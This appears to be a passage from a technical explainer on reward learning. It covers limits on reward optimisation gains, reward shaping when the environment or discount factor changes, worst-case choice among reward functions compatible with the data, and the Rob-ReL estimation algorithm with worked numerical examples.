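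Some training methods don't need the reward's scale. If a developer maximises expected reward subject to a fixed limit on the KL divergence, multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Best-of-N sampling needs only the order of the responses' rewards, because it generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

A fixed limit still leaves the developer to decide how far to optimise a reward learned from finite data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse a simple model of this choice. Responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons, no method can raise the average reward by more than

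σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the number of normal draws limits how far above average the best one is likely to be. This limit is 3.9σ when pM is 1,000 and 5.4σ with a thousand times as much data. Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K at roughly log(pM), because a smaller K forgoes possible gains and a larger K risks exploiting errors in the learned reward. The same upper bound holds for noise-free and Bradley–Terry answers, which makes sense because choosing the best relevant response requires knowing only how the responses rank.

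To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula fitted the resulting gains closely, with an R² between 97% and 99%. Since one reward model supplied all the preferences, the experiment doesn't show how well the formula would fit if annotators disagreed.

### Moving to a new environment

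Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete trajectories rule out redistribution of reward over next states but allow potential shaping. Shaping is harmless if only the transition probabilities change, because the cancellation of potentials along a trajectory depends on the discount factor and not on the trajectory's probability.

Suppose that in the three-state task, the first action on the long route leads to the middle state 90% of the time and straight to the goal otherwise, with a reward of 1 either way. The long route's expected return is 0.9 × 2.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.62, which is higher than the shortcut's return of 2. In a new environment, the same action leads straight to the goal half the time. The long route's expected return falls to 1.9, so the shortcut becomes the better choice.

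With the shaped rewards, the agent receives 5.5 for reaching the middle, −3 for going from there to the goal, 1 for going straight to the goal, and 2 for the shortcut. In the new environment, the expected return of the first action is 0.5 × (5.5 − 0.9 × 3) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.9, which is less than 2, so the agent correctly switches to the shortcut. An earlier example with similar rewards went wrong because the reward couldn't depend on the next state, so the agent received 5.5 even when it went straight to the goal.

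The guarantee fails if the new environment allows steps that were unreachable before. If the first action had always led to the middle, no trajectory would have included the step straight to the goal, so the comparisons would not have determined its reward. If the learned reward for that step were 10 instead of 1, the first action's expected return would appear to be 6.4, and the agent would never switch to the shortcut. Skalse and colleagues note that when the reachable states are very different, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning how it generalises beyond the data.

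A new environment may also end in a state where the old one continued. Suppose the task now stops at the middle state. Going there is worth 1, but under the shaped rewards it appears to be worth 5.5, so the agent wrongly prefers it to the shortcut. This happens because the task ends before the next step, which would have canceled the middle state's potential of 5.

Changing the discount factor is risky even when every step is familiar. Skalse and Abate prove that no data source that leaves shaping undetermined can guarantee an optimal policy under a different discount factor, unless the agent's actions don't affect the next state (Theorem 54). Even a tiny change can lead to the wrong choice. In the original three-state task, a potential of −100 at the middle state gives rewards of −89 and 102 on the long route, with the correct return of 2.8 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.89, these rewards give a return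 of 1.78 instead of the true 2.78, so the agent wrongly takes the shortcut. Penalising large rewards would make such an extreme case less likely, but would not rule out smaller errors.

### Choosing when the compatible rewards disagree

If the remaining reward functions recommend different actions and no more data are available, the developer still has to choose. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary compatible reward function and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss:

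choose x to minimise the maximum of L(r, x) over all compatible r.

Here x can be a policy, a prediction or a reward function, and L(r, x) is the loss from using x if r is the true reward function. The data are good enough for this use if the smallest achievable worst-case loss is low enough.

Suppose the gamble has even chances of r_win or −10, and noise-free comparisons show only that r_win is above 0. The developer also knows that r_win is at most 30. Compared with the better choice, always playing safe could lose up to 10 in expected reward, and always gambling could lose up to 5. Gambling two thirds of the time limits the loss to about 3.3, whatever r_win is. Minimizing the largest possible loss is a cautious criterion for a developer who can't say which values of r_win are more likely. If all values between 0 and 30 were equally likely, always gambling would have the highest expected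 reward.

Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which the ambiguity matters less. One compatible reward function gives three actions rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the other gives them 1 − Δ, 1 and 0. The best actions differ, so the example fails the yes-or-no test of Skalse and colleagues. But if Δ is 0.1, always taking the first action loses at most 0.1. The best mixture takes the first action about 91% of the time and the second otherwise, and loses at most about 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that mixing the first two actions equally would be better than always taking the first, but this would lose 0.5 if the first reward function is the true one.

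### Why the safest reward may not fit the data

When x is itself a reward function, the best choice may be one that the data rule out. Suppose two reward functions are compatible with the data:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second reward function | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Training an agent on either of the two reward functions could lose 1 if the other is true. Training on one that ranks action 3 highest would lose only 0.5 whichever is true, but neither of the two ranks it highest. Adding every weighted average of the two to the compatible set doesn't help, because each average gives one of the first two actions at least 0.5, which is what action 3 gets.

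The best choice can also lie outside the compatible set when the aim is to get the reward values themselves as accurate as possible. Suppose the set consists of (1, 1, 1), (−1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1), (1, 1, −1) and all their weighted averages. Choosing (0, 0, 0) guarantees that no single reward is off by more than 1. This choice is outside the set, because the three rewards in any member of the set add up to at least 1. The best choice inside the set is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), for which a single reward can be off by 4/3.

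How much the safest choice helps depends on the loss. If the loss is an ordinary distance, this choice can at best halve the worst-case error of an arbitrary compatible reward function (Proposition C.4). For other losses, it can eliminate the error. For example, a constant reward fits any optimal demonstration but may produce a useless policy. In the same task, a reward function that makes only the demonstrated policy optimal results in zero loss.

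### Rob-ReL

Finding the choice with the smallest worst-case loss can be computationally hard. Lazzati and Metelli give an efficient algorithm, Rob-ReL, for estimating how much higher one policy's expected return is than another's under a person's unknown reward function. It accepts three kinds of data: demonstrations that are within a stated distance of optimal, noise-free comparisons of trajectories, and noise-free comparisons of whole policies. The algorithm has three steps:

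1. Estimate from recorded trajectories how often each policy visits each state and takes each action. For demonstrations, also explore the environment to estimate its transition probabilities.
2. Find the smallest and largest differences in expected return, m and M, among all compatible reward functions. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the reward function to lower or raise the difference, while adjusting penalties for contradicting the data.
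3. Return the midpoint (m + M)/2 as the estimate and (M − m)/2 as the largest possible error.

The second step is tractable because the difference in return is linear in the rewards and the compatible set is convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate's error exceeds the smallest achievable worst-case error by at most ε, and the reported error bound is also accurate to within ε (Theorem 5.3). For a task with S states, A actions and H steps, the number of recorded trajectories needed for each policy is at most of order

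SAH⁵ · log(1/δ)/(ε²ξ²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee assumes that some reward function satisfies every constraint from the data with a margin of at least ξ. This excludes exact ties and demonstrators assumed to be perfectly optimal, because neither leaves any margin. The bound is also very loose. With 12 states, 3 actions, 5 steps, and ε and ξ both at 0.1, it exceeds a billion trajectories even before the logarithmic factors.

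Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the method with a task of that size. A simulated person, Alice, values three kinds of object on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner receives one set of demonstrations, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons, and has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference in return is 0.39. Rob-ReL computes the range of differences compatible with the feedback, −0.62 to 1.02, and returns the midpoint, 0.20, which has a maximum error of 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary compatible reward function would have a maximum error of 1.64.

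The estimate is off by only 0.19, but the interval includes negative values, so it's unclear from the data which policy Alice prefers. The experiment also used exact policies and transition probabilities, so it didn't test the first step of the algorithm. The ICLR 2026 version, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*, adds simulations to examine the algorithm's performance.

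The error bound also depends on every answer being correct. If Alice picks the worse trajectory by mistake, her true reward function is no longer in the compatible set, and the true difference may lie outside the interval. Stronger assumptions can also make the results look more certain than they are. Assuming that a demonstrator is within 0.1 of optimal instead of within 1 can only shrink the interval, but if the assumption is wrong, the reported bound doesn't account for the resulting error.
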